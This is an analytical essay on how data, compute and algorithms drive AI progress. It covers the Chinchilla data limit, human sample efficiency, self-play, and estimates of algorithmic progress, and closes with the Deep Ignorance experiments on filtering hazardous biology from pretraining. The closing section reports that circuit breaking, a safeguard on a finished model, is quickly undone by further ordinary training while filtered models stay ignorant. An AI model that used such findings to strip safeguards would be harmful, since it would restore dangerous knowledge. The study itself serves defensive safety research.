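Now suppose compute becomes free and the model can grow without limit. The size term falls to zero. The developer can then reduce the text from D to some smaller amount D′, until the data term alone is as large as the two terms used to be together:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

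Solving for the ratio gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this factor is about 8.5. To match a model trained compute-optimally on 30 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would still need 3.5 trillion. The factor does not depend on the constants A, B and E, so it is the same at every scale.

### What the limit covers

The factor of 8.5 applies to compute-optimal models, but many real models are not compute-optimal. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained its smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. With these numbers, the formula's size term is about twice as large as its data term, so an infinitely large model could match this one with about 55 times less text. The formula may not hold this far from the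 experiments it is based on, but some developers can replace more data with compute than the factor of 8.5 implies.

The answer also depends on the constants. A 2024 re-analysis by Epoch AI researchers put α at about 0.35 and β at about 0.37, which gives a factor of about 7. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts the limit at roughly 10 and claims that other constants would not change the nature of the result. That claim holds for both these fits, but if both exponents were 0.1, the factor would be 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

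The Chinchilla law describes transformers that learn by predicting the next token of ordinary text. The derivation shows that making those models bigger can't save much data. A different learning method could have a smaller B or a larger β, or follow another formula. The law doesn't rule out a learner that needs a thousand times less text, but it doesn't show how to build one.

Theorists have described a learner that needs very little data. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Its total prediction error stays below a bound that grows with the length of the shortest program that generates the data, so if the data follow a simple rule, it will find the rule after few examples. Nobody can run it, because it needs infinite compute.

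The same bound implies that better learning can't replace data that follows no short rule. A rule of grammar is short and applies to billions of sentences, so an ideal learner could work it out from a small sample. Ten million people's phone numbers follow no short rule, so even an ideal learner would have to see the list. A better algorithm could therefore replace much general text but few of the records used for surveillance.

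### Getting more from the same text

Developers now have a practical reason to study this, because compute is growing faster than the supply of good text. The simplest response is to reuse text. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues ran about 400 training runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as the equivalent amount of new text. After that, each extra pass helped less, until further passes didn't help at all.

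In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens, which is tiny by current standards. If you train a larger model for longer on so little text, it starts to memorise its examples and gets worse at predicting other text. The team prevented this by penalising large weights about thirty times more strongly than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions.

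When they extrapolated the results to unlimited compute, the combined method did as well as their baseline would have with 5.17 times as much text. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but the team distilled the group into a single model an eighth of the size that kept 83% of the benefit from averaging. Their fitted curves suggest that the gain would persist with more data. That is a long extrapolation, since Inkling's 45-trillion-token training set is over 200,000 times larger than theirs.

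Gains have been bigger in video games. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, a program that learned each of 26 Atari games from about two hours of play. It scored close to what DQN, an earlier program from DeepMind, had scored with 500 times as much play. EfficientZero learns to predict how a game will respond to its moves and uses these predictions to plan ahead, so it does much more calculation for every minute of real play.

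These results support the view that algorithms can replace data, but these algorithms tend to use more compute, so a poorly funded group with little data would not necessarily benefit. The developers with the most chips are best placed to use them, and those developers also tend to have the most data.

### How much less data people need

People learn from far less language than any of these models. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million by adulthood. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Inkling's 45 trillion is more than 200,000 times the human figure, and at the top of Patel's range the ratio is close to a million.

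Patel finds a similar gap in driving. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data for their self-driving cars, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of earlier experience. He doubts that sample efficiency has improved much in recent years and thinks most of the progress has come from more and better data.

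One objection is that evolution gave people a head start. Humans are born with a brain shaped by billions of years of natural selection, whereas a language model starts from random numbers. Patel replies that the human genome is only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is too small to hold a trained network. Even 3 gigabytes is probably an overestimate, since a genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, which a computer could store in less than one gigabyte.

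Patel suggests that evolution instead found good settings for learning, such as what the brain should try to predict or seek out. If he is right, this supports Yudkowsky, because the instructions for building a very efficient learner would fit into a file smaller than many phone apps, however hard they may be to discover. Patel also points out that evolution can't explain why a pretrained model still needs so many examples of each new skill, when an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

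Earlier learning still explains a good deal of why people pick up new tasks quickly. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues asked people to play a simple video game with ladders, keys and monsters. It took them under two minutes. When the researchers changed the pictures so that players could no longer tell what anything was or which surfaces they could climb, the game took over 20 minutes, and many players fell back on memorising moves. In a related game, hiding what objects were and what they did made little difference to an RL program, because it had no prior knowledge of such objects. Comparisons that count only the hours someone spends on a new task therefore exaggerate how quickly humans learn.

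Another objection is that people learn from their senses as well as from language. Patel accepts that sensory experience could raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which seems about right on one rough measure. Villalobos and colleagues used 30 tokens per image. At that rate, someone who saw a new image every waking second for 18 years would take in about 11 billion tokens. Other ways of counting give far larger numbers, because the eyes send the brain a huge amount of raw information, most of it repetitive.

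Patel replies that blind people and deaf people are just as intelligent as everyone else, so the missing sensory data can't be what makes humans smart. The point about blindness is strong, since vision supplies most of the data. His further claim that deaf people who sign take in far less language than 200 million words is weaker, because a deaf child who grows up among fluent signers sees language all day. Children who get neither speech nor sign early often have lasting difficulties with language, which suggests that people need a fair amount of data too.

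A third objection, which Patel's essay doesn't discuss, is that trained models already pick up new tasks from a few examples in their context window, the text they can read at once. Comparing this with an adult learning something new may be fairer, and it makes the gap much smaller. But what a model learns this way disappears when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it and supplies it again. This kind of learning also works best when the new task resembles something in the training data, so it depends on the trillions of tokens the model was trained on.

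Patel considers whether larger models would close the gap. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and he puts the largest models at about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, models could grow twentyfold before matching the brain. But he uses the scaling law to argue that even infinitely large models would need only about ten times less data, which is far too small a saving to close the gap. He concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve.

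The conclusion seems right for pretraining as developers do it now. The objections reduce the gap, perhaps by a lot, but don't remove it. If experience were the only difference, a developer could have an AI watch videos and explore virtual worlds for the equivalent of 16 years, then teach it to drive in 20 hours. No one has managed this, although it would be far cheaper than what self-driving car companies have done.

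Some people respond to the gap by expecting someone to find a much better learning algorithm, after which a powerful AI might need little data and modest hardware. Others take the gap as a sign that human-level AI is a long way off, because nobody knows what is missing. Patel postpones the question of whether AI systems doing research could find what is missing themselves, given how inefficiently they learn.

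He also argues that inefficient learning may not matter much commercially. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would not be worth training, but an AI developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over billions of uses. The same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities that consist of common tasks with plenty of examples. Sample efficiency matters more for rare or novel tasks, where no developer can buy enough examples.

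### Learning without human examples

In games such as Go, a program can make its own training examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, learned Go without studying any human games. It used a single neural network to suggest moves and estimate who would win. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, which produced better choices than the network's first suggestions. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict the game's winner more accurately. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated over millions of games.

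AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go in three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the debate. People had spent centuries working out how to play Go well, and AlphaGo Zero used none of that knowledge and played better as a result. It was also simpler than earlier versions of AlphaGo, which had used separate networks to choose moves and judge positions. He also emphasised that Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than any human in about two years.

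Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like the methods computers use to sort lists. Such tools can be superhuman at particular jobs. He still thought an AI able to do most of the work in an economy would need a complicated combination of many tools and much detail, so finding one more tool was weak evidence either way.

DeepMind soon generalised the method in AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed no records of human games because it used a lot of compute to generate its own. However, it was not sample-efficient, as it played over 40 million games of chess in training, far more than any person could play in a lifetime.

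This was possible because the rules of chess are short and exact. A computer can work out precisely what position follows from any move, so a simulated game is as real as one played over a board. The rules also determine whether the program won, lost or drew, so nobody can win by merely seeming to play well. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system, but pointed out that people still took centuries to learn to play it.

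Few dangerous tasks have both features. A proposed pathogen has to work in living cells, which no simulator reproduces exactly. A persuasive message has to work on a person, and a model that practises on simulated people may learn to exploit faults in the simulation. Finding flaws in software is closer to chess, since it allows the automatic checks described earlier. But a test machine may differ from the real network, and it doesn't include the staff who might notice unusual activity.

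DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft II, a more complicated strategy game in which players can't see the whole map and choose from an enormous number of possible actions. It first imitated human games, then played against versions of itself for the equivalent of thousands of years. The game still had exact rules and perfect scoring, but the human examples gave AlphaStar a useful starting point that random play would have been slow to find.

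Large language models resemble AlphaStar more than AlphaZero. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of its argument also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, since a simple architecture with a lot of compute had beaten many specialised programs. His point about simplicity is fair, but the GPT models, unlike AlphaGo Zero, learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they don't show that an AI can do without human knowledge. Later models added RL, but only after learning from this writing. As Patel explains, RL can only reinforce a correct solution if the model has some chance of producing one, and developers often buy demonstrations from human experts to give it that chance.

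### Who gains when learning improves

If a better method appears, it will change both who can build a dangerous system and how capable the best one is. Tucker and colleagues describe these as the access effect and the performance effect.

The Chinchilla law gives an idea of their size. Suppose one developer has 10 billion tokens and another has 10 trillion, and both can afford models so large that the model-size term hardly matters. Their data terms are about 0.65 and 0.09. If both adopt a new method that makes each token worth ten, the terms fall to about 0.34 and 0.05. The difference between the two developers shrinks by almost half, but the one with more data is still ahead. A loss that used to take 10 trillion tokens now takes 1 trillion, so more developers can reach it.

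How much this matters depends on what the loss allows someone to do. According to Tucker and colleagues, many tasks have a threshold below which a system is almost useless. For example, a self-driving car that crashes every hundred miles is no use to anyone. If better learning lifts only the best-supplied developers over such a threshold, it can increase their advantage. Other tasks have a ceiling, and as the leaders approach it, everyone else can catch up. Face recognition is one such task, so over time a government would need less data of its own to track people with cameras.

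Tucker and colleagues also mention small teams inside large organisations. A government agency may hold plenty of records but have managers who doubt that AI will be useful. If a team there can build a working prototype from a small sample of the records, it may persuade the managers to let it use the rest. Better sample efficiency could therefore lead to more use of stored personal data, even though each system needs less data.

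Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make a related argument about compute in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They combine better algorithms with cheaper hardware and ask how much performance an investor gets for a given sum. Training a program to classify images in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then anyone could afford that level of performance, but the largest investors could use the same improvements to build something better.

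They conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in models from the largest investors and spread to others later. Governments and companies could use the time in between to prepare, for example by having the stronger models find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where defending could be much harder than attacking, even with a better model.

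Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why the real gap could differ from the one in their basic model. Leading developers may keep their best algorithms secret, so that only they benefit and their lead grows. But a developer can also publish a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them gets the result of the training data and compute without having to obtain either, and the developer can't take the weights back.

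Their formula also assumes that everyone has enough training data. This is reasonable for general abilities, since the largest investors can usually buy or generate the data they need. But if an ability depends on records that only one organization holds and others can't buy or simulate, such as a nation's phone logs, that organization might develop the ability first with far less compute.

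## Measurements of what drove past progress

Language models are far more capable than they were a decade ago, and several groups of researchers have tried to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute, algorithms and data. Some fit a statistical curve to figures on released models. Others train models, usually small ones, with old and new methods under controlled conditions.

### Fitting curves to released models

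Researchers using the statistical method estimate how much extra compute should have improved models, and call the rest of the improvement algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. The remainder can include gains from almost any other source. If a developer improves its model by replacing spam with textbooks in the training data, the method counts the gain as algorithmic progress even though no algorithm has changed.

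Epoch AI describes two ways to do the subtraction. The simpler way is to pick a test score and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it fell from model to model. This can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million-fold in a year. The other way is to fit a formula linking compute, release date and performance to all the models at once. This is less sensitive to any one pair of models, but the estimate can be far off if the formula is wrong.

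The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the resulting efficiency gain at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, while the compute that developers used grew about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, compute would then account for about 60% of the progress and everything else for about 40%.

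The estimate is much less certain than these figures suggest. Epoch AI has recalculated its range with newer data and compared it with later estimates by Ho's group, by Aaron Scher, and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The table gives the factor by which the compute needed for fixed performance falls each year. The ranges are 95% intervals, except Scher's, which is 80%.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
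|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |

Over ten years, the bottom of the first range would give a 58-fold gain, and the top would give about a 10¹⁸-fold gain. Even these intervals assume the formula is right. Ho's 2024 formula treats all developers as having equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls the objection potentially devastating. He still thinks progress is fast. His best guess, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

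Efficiency gains of 10× a year are hard to explain by algorithms alone. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would have to use compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Both models are transformers, and Ho doubts that their designs differ enough to account for such a large gain.

Distillation explains some gains of this kind. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the compute that trained the smaller model, so DistilBERT appears to be a gain of more than thirtyfold, even though making it also required the compute that trained BERT.

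Ho's group tried to split the 2024 estimate. In their main fit, most of the progress came from data efficiency, meaning that newer models needed less text rather than fewer parameters. Small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse this result. A model can also need less text either because it learns better or because the text is better, so even a firm result would not have shown which was responsible.

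### What 809 models show about the frontier

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, divided the remainder further. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression explains a model's score by its compute, release period and developer. The release period captures field-wide improvements, and the developer term captures whatever one company does better than others. They attribute the rest to the individual model.

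Across all the models, compute explained about a third of the variation in scores and the developer about 14%. Nearly half remained unexplained. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%. That is an improvement of 2.5 points in log-odds, the scale the regression uses, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Extra compute contributed 2.9 points, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while differences specific to the individual models subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

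The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 5,000 times that for Llama 2 70B, is an outside estimate. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose figures came from the same source, compute was still the main driver at the frontier.

The regression has no separate term for data, so it doesn't isolate how much data contributed. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a developer that doubles its training text also doubles its compute, and the regression counts the benefit of more text as a benefit of compute. Any benefit from better text is included in the effects of the developer, the release period or the individual model. The paper lists high-quality datasets and teacher models among the reasons one company can be more efficient than another. The study shows that, at the frontier, better methods and better text together contributed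 much less than training bigger models on more text.

Below the frontier, efficiency mattered more. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15%, after correcting for guessing, was Google's Flan-UL2. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached that score with about one-fiftieth of the compute. If smaller developers are included, the compute needed fell nearly 8,000-fold. Better methods and data help a group that wants an ability the leaders had two years ago much more than they help a group trying to overtake the leaders.

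Shared progress cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year. That is close to the 2024 estimate by Ho's group. However, in the regression, the entire gain falls between the first and second periods and none in the third, so a smooth yearly rate may be misleading. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which developers train with RL to work through a problem before answering, so it misses much of the progress since late 2024.

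### Taking improvements out again

Gundlach and colleagues tested algorithms directly by training a small modern transformer, replacing one part at a time with an older version, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes since 2017 made little difference. New activation functions, ways of encoding word order, methods of stabilising the network and a newer optimiser each gave less than a twofold gain in compute efficiency. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9×.

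They then added estimates from other papers for changes they hadn't tested. They allowed 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76×, 290 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho's group had inferred from released models.

Most of the missing factor seems to come from scale. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that process text one token at a time while keeping a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew as the models improved. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated the trend to 2023 compute budgets, the advantage reached 352 times.

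A change in how developers spend compute also mattered more at larger scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. The Chinchilla team showed in 2022 that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size, and by 2023 this correction gave a gain of about 3.7×. Gundlach and colleagues count it as algorithmic progress because it changed how developers trained their models, although the change was to use more data.

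Including another 2.6× from improvements that work equally well at every size, the total algorithmic gain at 2023 budgets is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total is only about 20×, less than the 32× that a decade of Moore's law would give. The biggest algorithmic gains of the period therefore went to developers with a lot of compute. Those developers also needed a lot of text, since a million times more compute means a thousand times more text if model size and text grow equally fast. Over this period, algorithms seem to have made large amounts of data more useful without removing the need for them.

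The measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on scale and on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose a developer adopted mixture-of-experts transformers once and then changed only the amount of compute. Its algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over them grows with scale, but would show no improvement compared with ordinary transformers.

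*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that algorithmic progress so far has favoured large scales, but suggests this may be because researchers were developing algorithms for growing amounts of compute. They might have found different algorithms if compute had stayed fixed. If so, past progress would be weak evidence of how well algorithms could do without more compute.

These results depend on a very long extrapolation from small models, as Epoch AI pointed out. They also depend on how well the researchers tuned their LSTMs, since better tuning would reduce the transformer's advantage. The total fell by about half, from 6,930× in an earlier version of the paper to 3,360× in the current one.

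### The gap that readers gave to data

The 22,000× that Ho's group estimated is still about 6.5 times as large as 3,360×. The gap was 3.2× in the earlier version of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data selection, better tokenisers, many small innovations or errors in their own curves could explain it. Some readers treated the gap as a measurement of data's contribution. One took the paper as support for the view that data had driven most progress, while another thought a literal reading would limit data to a factor of about three.

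Fogelson, one of the paper's authors, corrected both readings in an online comment. The paper doesn't claim that data must fill the gap, and it makes no claim about what drove broader improvements in ability. The experiments measured loss, not performance on useful tasks, and did not compare datasets. Better data could have made models much more useful without affecting the 22,000× figure, which is also based on how well models predict text. The size of the gap therefore doesn't set a minimum or maximum for how much data contributed.

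### Why loss can't compare datasets

Loss is a fair measure only when every model trains on the same text, because some text is easier to predict. A model trained only on weather reports could have a very low loss on other weather reports but have learned almost nothing else. In the Chinchilla law, changing the text changes E, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have.

Testing every model on the same text favors the model whose training data looks most like that text. A model trained on forum posts might predict new forum posts better than a model trained on textbooks, even if the textbook model could answer more science questions. To compare datasets, researchers therefore need to test what the models can do.

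### The Patel and Han experiment

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, published an experiment of this kind on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public training recipe and a public body of text, or corpus. Each recipe included the architecture, the optimiser and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo-2's in 2025.

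The 2019 corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 corpus was UltraFineWeb, which draws on much larger collections of web pages and filters them more carefully. Newer corpora like this one can be filtered with a classifier, a smaller model that predicts which pages will improve a language model's performance.

Patel and Han trained every recipe on every corpus, for a total of 49 combinations. They used five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP for their scaling curves and ran all 49 combinations at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At each budget, they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and text. They used the same tokeniser and maximum text length throughout. They trained each model for the scaling curves at least three times from different random starting points, but had the resources for only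 one run of each combination in the full set of 49.

They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests with mostly multiple-choice questions. They worked out how much less compute a newer recipe or corpus needed to match an older one's score. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 data gave a 12.0× gain over the 2019 data, and the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7× gain over the 2019 recipe.

Spread over six years, these gains are 1.51× a year for data and 1.24× for recipes. If they multiplied, together they would give a gain of about 44×, or 1.88× a year. But Patel and Han report an overall rate of only 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total, from comparing the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data. Making both changes therefore reduced the compute needed by a factor only about a third as large as the separate results would suggest.

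Patel and Han don't explain the shortfall, but it can be consistent with their finding that the two gains are mostly independent, because they tested independence using scores instead of compute. A formula that gives each recipe and each corpus a fixed number of points accounts for 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. Points can add up this way even if the compute savings don't multiply, for example if scores rise slowly at the smallest budgets. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall. They measured a gain of 7.9× when they combined the changes, compared with the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

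The choice of test also affected the results. Models trained on the Pile, which draws on 22 sources including scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, did much worse on OLMES than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because OLMES consists of questions in ordinary English, and training on patents and code does little to help a model answer them. A test of hacking ability could easily reverse the ranking. The 12.0× gain is therefore for general knowledge and simple reasoning, and the gain for any dangerous capability could be quite different.

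### What small models can miss

The largest training runs of 2025 used well over ten million times as much compute as the largest run in this experiment. Patel and Han give two reasons to expect data filtering to matter less and recipes to matter more in bigger models.

Bad text wastes much of a small model's limited capacity. A large model can learn much more, and may do better with a huge mixed corpus than with a small clean one repeated dozens of times. Many recent recipe changes were designed to make large runs possible by keeping training stable or fitting the model into the memory of the available chips. Those problems hardly arise at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so solving them brings little measurable benefit at that scale.

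The amount of data also had almost no effect on the result. Compute-optimal training uses roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, and even the oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has 9 billion. The 12.0× gain must therefore have come almost entirely from better text. OpenWebText would be far too small for a run the size of a modern frontier model, so the newer corpora would have an additional advantage there that this experiment could not detect.

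Some evidence comes from larger models. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study by Li and others that compared datasets using 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, up to a thousand times Patel and Han's largest budget. Most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, but Li's team claimed a 10× gain for its own newer dataset. Better filtering therefore still seems to help at that scale, though the gain depends on which datasets researchers compare.

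Steven Byrnes reached a roughly similar split by a different method in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He looked at nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, more efficient use of the hardware 2.5 and better data 8. He chose these guesses to fit the total, and he admits he has never trained a language model. Whether data or algorithms contributed more also depends on what counts as an algorithm, since data's factor of 8 is larger than the 5 for learning algorithms alone but smaller than the 12.5 for learning algorithms and efficient hardware use combined.

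All these retraining experiments concern pretraining, but Patel and Han themselves think so much progress since 2024 has come from RL that pretraining is no longer the most important part of the question.

### Whether better filtering is data or an algorithm

Before the experiment, the AI researcher Beren Millidge had argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really data progress. As Epoch AI summarises his case, developers have moved from messy web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. His examples include Microsoft's Phi series, small models trained largely on synthetic text. This fits the regression by Mertens and colleagues, in which Microsoft used compute about 60 times more efficiently than small developers.

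Ho finds the argument plausible but incomplete. Some statistical studies tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data, and still found very fast progress. But models improved a good deal in the year before he wrote, without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than algorithms whose benefits depend on scale.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagrees with Millidge's label. In an interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*), recorded while the experiment was still under way, he said the move from OpenWebText to FineWeb, an earlier filtered web corpus, was "better described as an algorithmic improvement". His reason was that researchers with some chips had tested different ways of collecting and filtering pages and kept the ones that produced better models,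 without anyone having to pay experts to write the new text.

Greenblatt accepted that the web might also have become better training material, since more people had posted on it by 2026, but he expected this to matter much less than better filtering. Patel accepted that such filtering was closer to engineering than to buying data.

Under these two definitions, the same experiment gives opposite answers:

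| Treatment of data curation | Gain from data | Gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as data | 12.0× | 3.7× |
| Counts as an algorithm | close to 1× | about 15× |

The second row assumes that Greenblatt is right about the web and that newer pages contributed almost nothing. Patel and Han did not test this, but a researcher could by running the 2025 filters on web pages collected in 2019. A corpus nearly as good as UltraFineWeb would show that the gain came from the filters, while a much worse one would show that the newer pages mattered.

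Greenblatt's definition is more useful for deciding whether access to data limits AI. Someone with a copy of the public web can benefit from a better filter without obtaining new text. A law restricting access to databases would not prevent this, but secrecy about filtering methods might. Millidge's definition is better for predicting how long progress can continue, because eventually there are no more good pages for better filters to find. Patel and Han note that most of their corpora are selections from the same archive, Common Crawl.

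Neither definition works well for material that people create specifically for training. Patel argued that models had become good at programming largely because experts wrote examples and built RL environments. Greenblatt thought that knowing which environments to build, and using AI to build them, had mattered more than hiring more experts.

Greenblatt proposed testing this by having one team train a model with the best current methods but very little help from human experts, while another team uses 2024 methods with a great deal of expert help. He expected the first team to do quite well. But he noted that if an existing model such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 builds the training tasks, it may be hard to tell whether the method can produce anything more capable than Mythos 5.

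### Whether past progress needed personal data

The 12.0× gain came from public web pages. Some of them contain information about identifiable people, but Patel and Han did not need a company's email or a government's health records. Their result therefore doesn't support the claim that personal data stores drove progress, whichever column of the table the gain belongs in. Such records might still drive future progress, since none of the comparisons tested what they would add.

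Google and Meta hold two of the world's largest stores of personal data, and the regression by Mertens and colleagues allows a rough estimate of their advantage over small developers. Converting its coefficients into compute gives an advantage of about 6× for Google and 5× for Meta, compared with about 62× for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and about 23× for the Chinese start-up 01.AI.

If training on personal data had given a large advantage, Google and Meta would probably have done better. But they may have trained little on their private records, and Meta reportedly used no user data for Llama 3. Nvidia's figure may also reflect its skill at distilling small models from larger ones. Still, the comparison shows that a developer without a large consumer business could be among the most efficient of this period.

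Better filtering could still make private records more valuable. Most email is of little use for training, but a classifier that can find the best few per cent of the web might also find the few messages in which an engineer explains why a design failed. A company with such an archive could test this with Patel and Han's method, by training one model with the filtered messages and another without them, then comparing the two on tests of engineering or computer security.

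## Experiments that remove hazardous data from training

If an AI's dangerous abilities come from its training data, a model trained without the dangerous material should lack them. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by training one model on an ordinary collection of text and another on the same collection with certain scientific subjects removed. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the best-known of these experiments, argues that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help anyone make one, even if it never refuses a request.

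A test like this can show that a model needed the data, but not that the data was what limited its capability. A bicycle factory with ten thousand spare wheels would stop production if someone took all its wheels away, but buying more wheels wouldn't raise its output.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had a language model go through about 15,000 scientific papers and list specialist terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The papers came from a set collected by the makers of WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. After a second check, the list had 6,178 terms. The team treated any training document with at least two of these terms as suspect.

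The team's strong filter discarded every suspect document, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining set and 9.4% of those in a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end. The weak filter treated the main set the same way, but in the final set a small classifier checked each suspect document and restored those that looked harmless, so the filter removed only 5.0% of that set. Even if the team used the classifier on both sets, filtering would add less than 1% to training compute.

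Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained for slightly more than one pass over the remaining data to match the unfiltered model's token count.

WMDP asks factual questions about biology that experts consider a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Test-takers can beat chance without knowing the biology, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien's team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others.

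| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored at about chance when they rated each answer separately. On multiple choice, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, perhaps because the options in some questions still contained clues. General ability hardly changed. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading comprehension test, so it probably isn't evidence that removing biology data makes a model smarter.

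### Putting the knowledge back

A low score can also mean that a model has the knowledge but doesn't show it. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further. For comparison, they did the same to an unfiltered model after applying circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous subjects. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology soon undid the circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that the circuit-broken model still had the knowledge and that the filtered models didn't.

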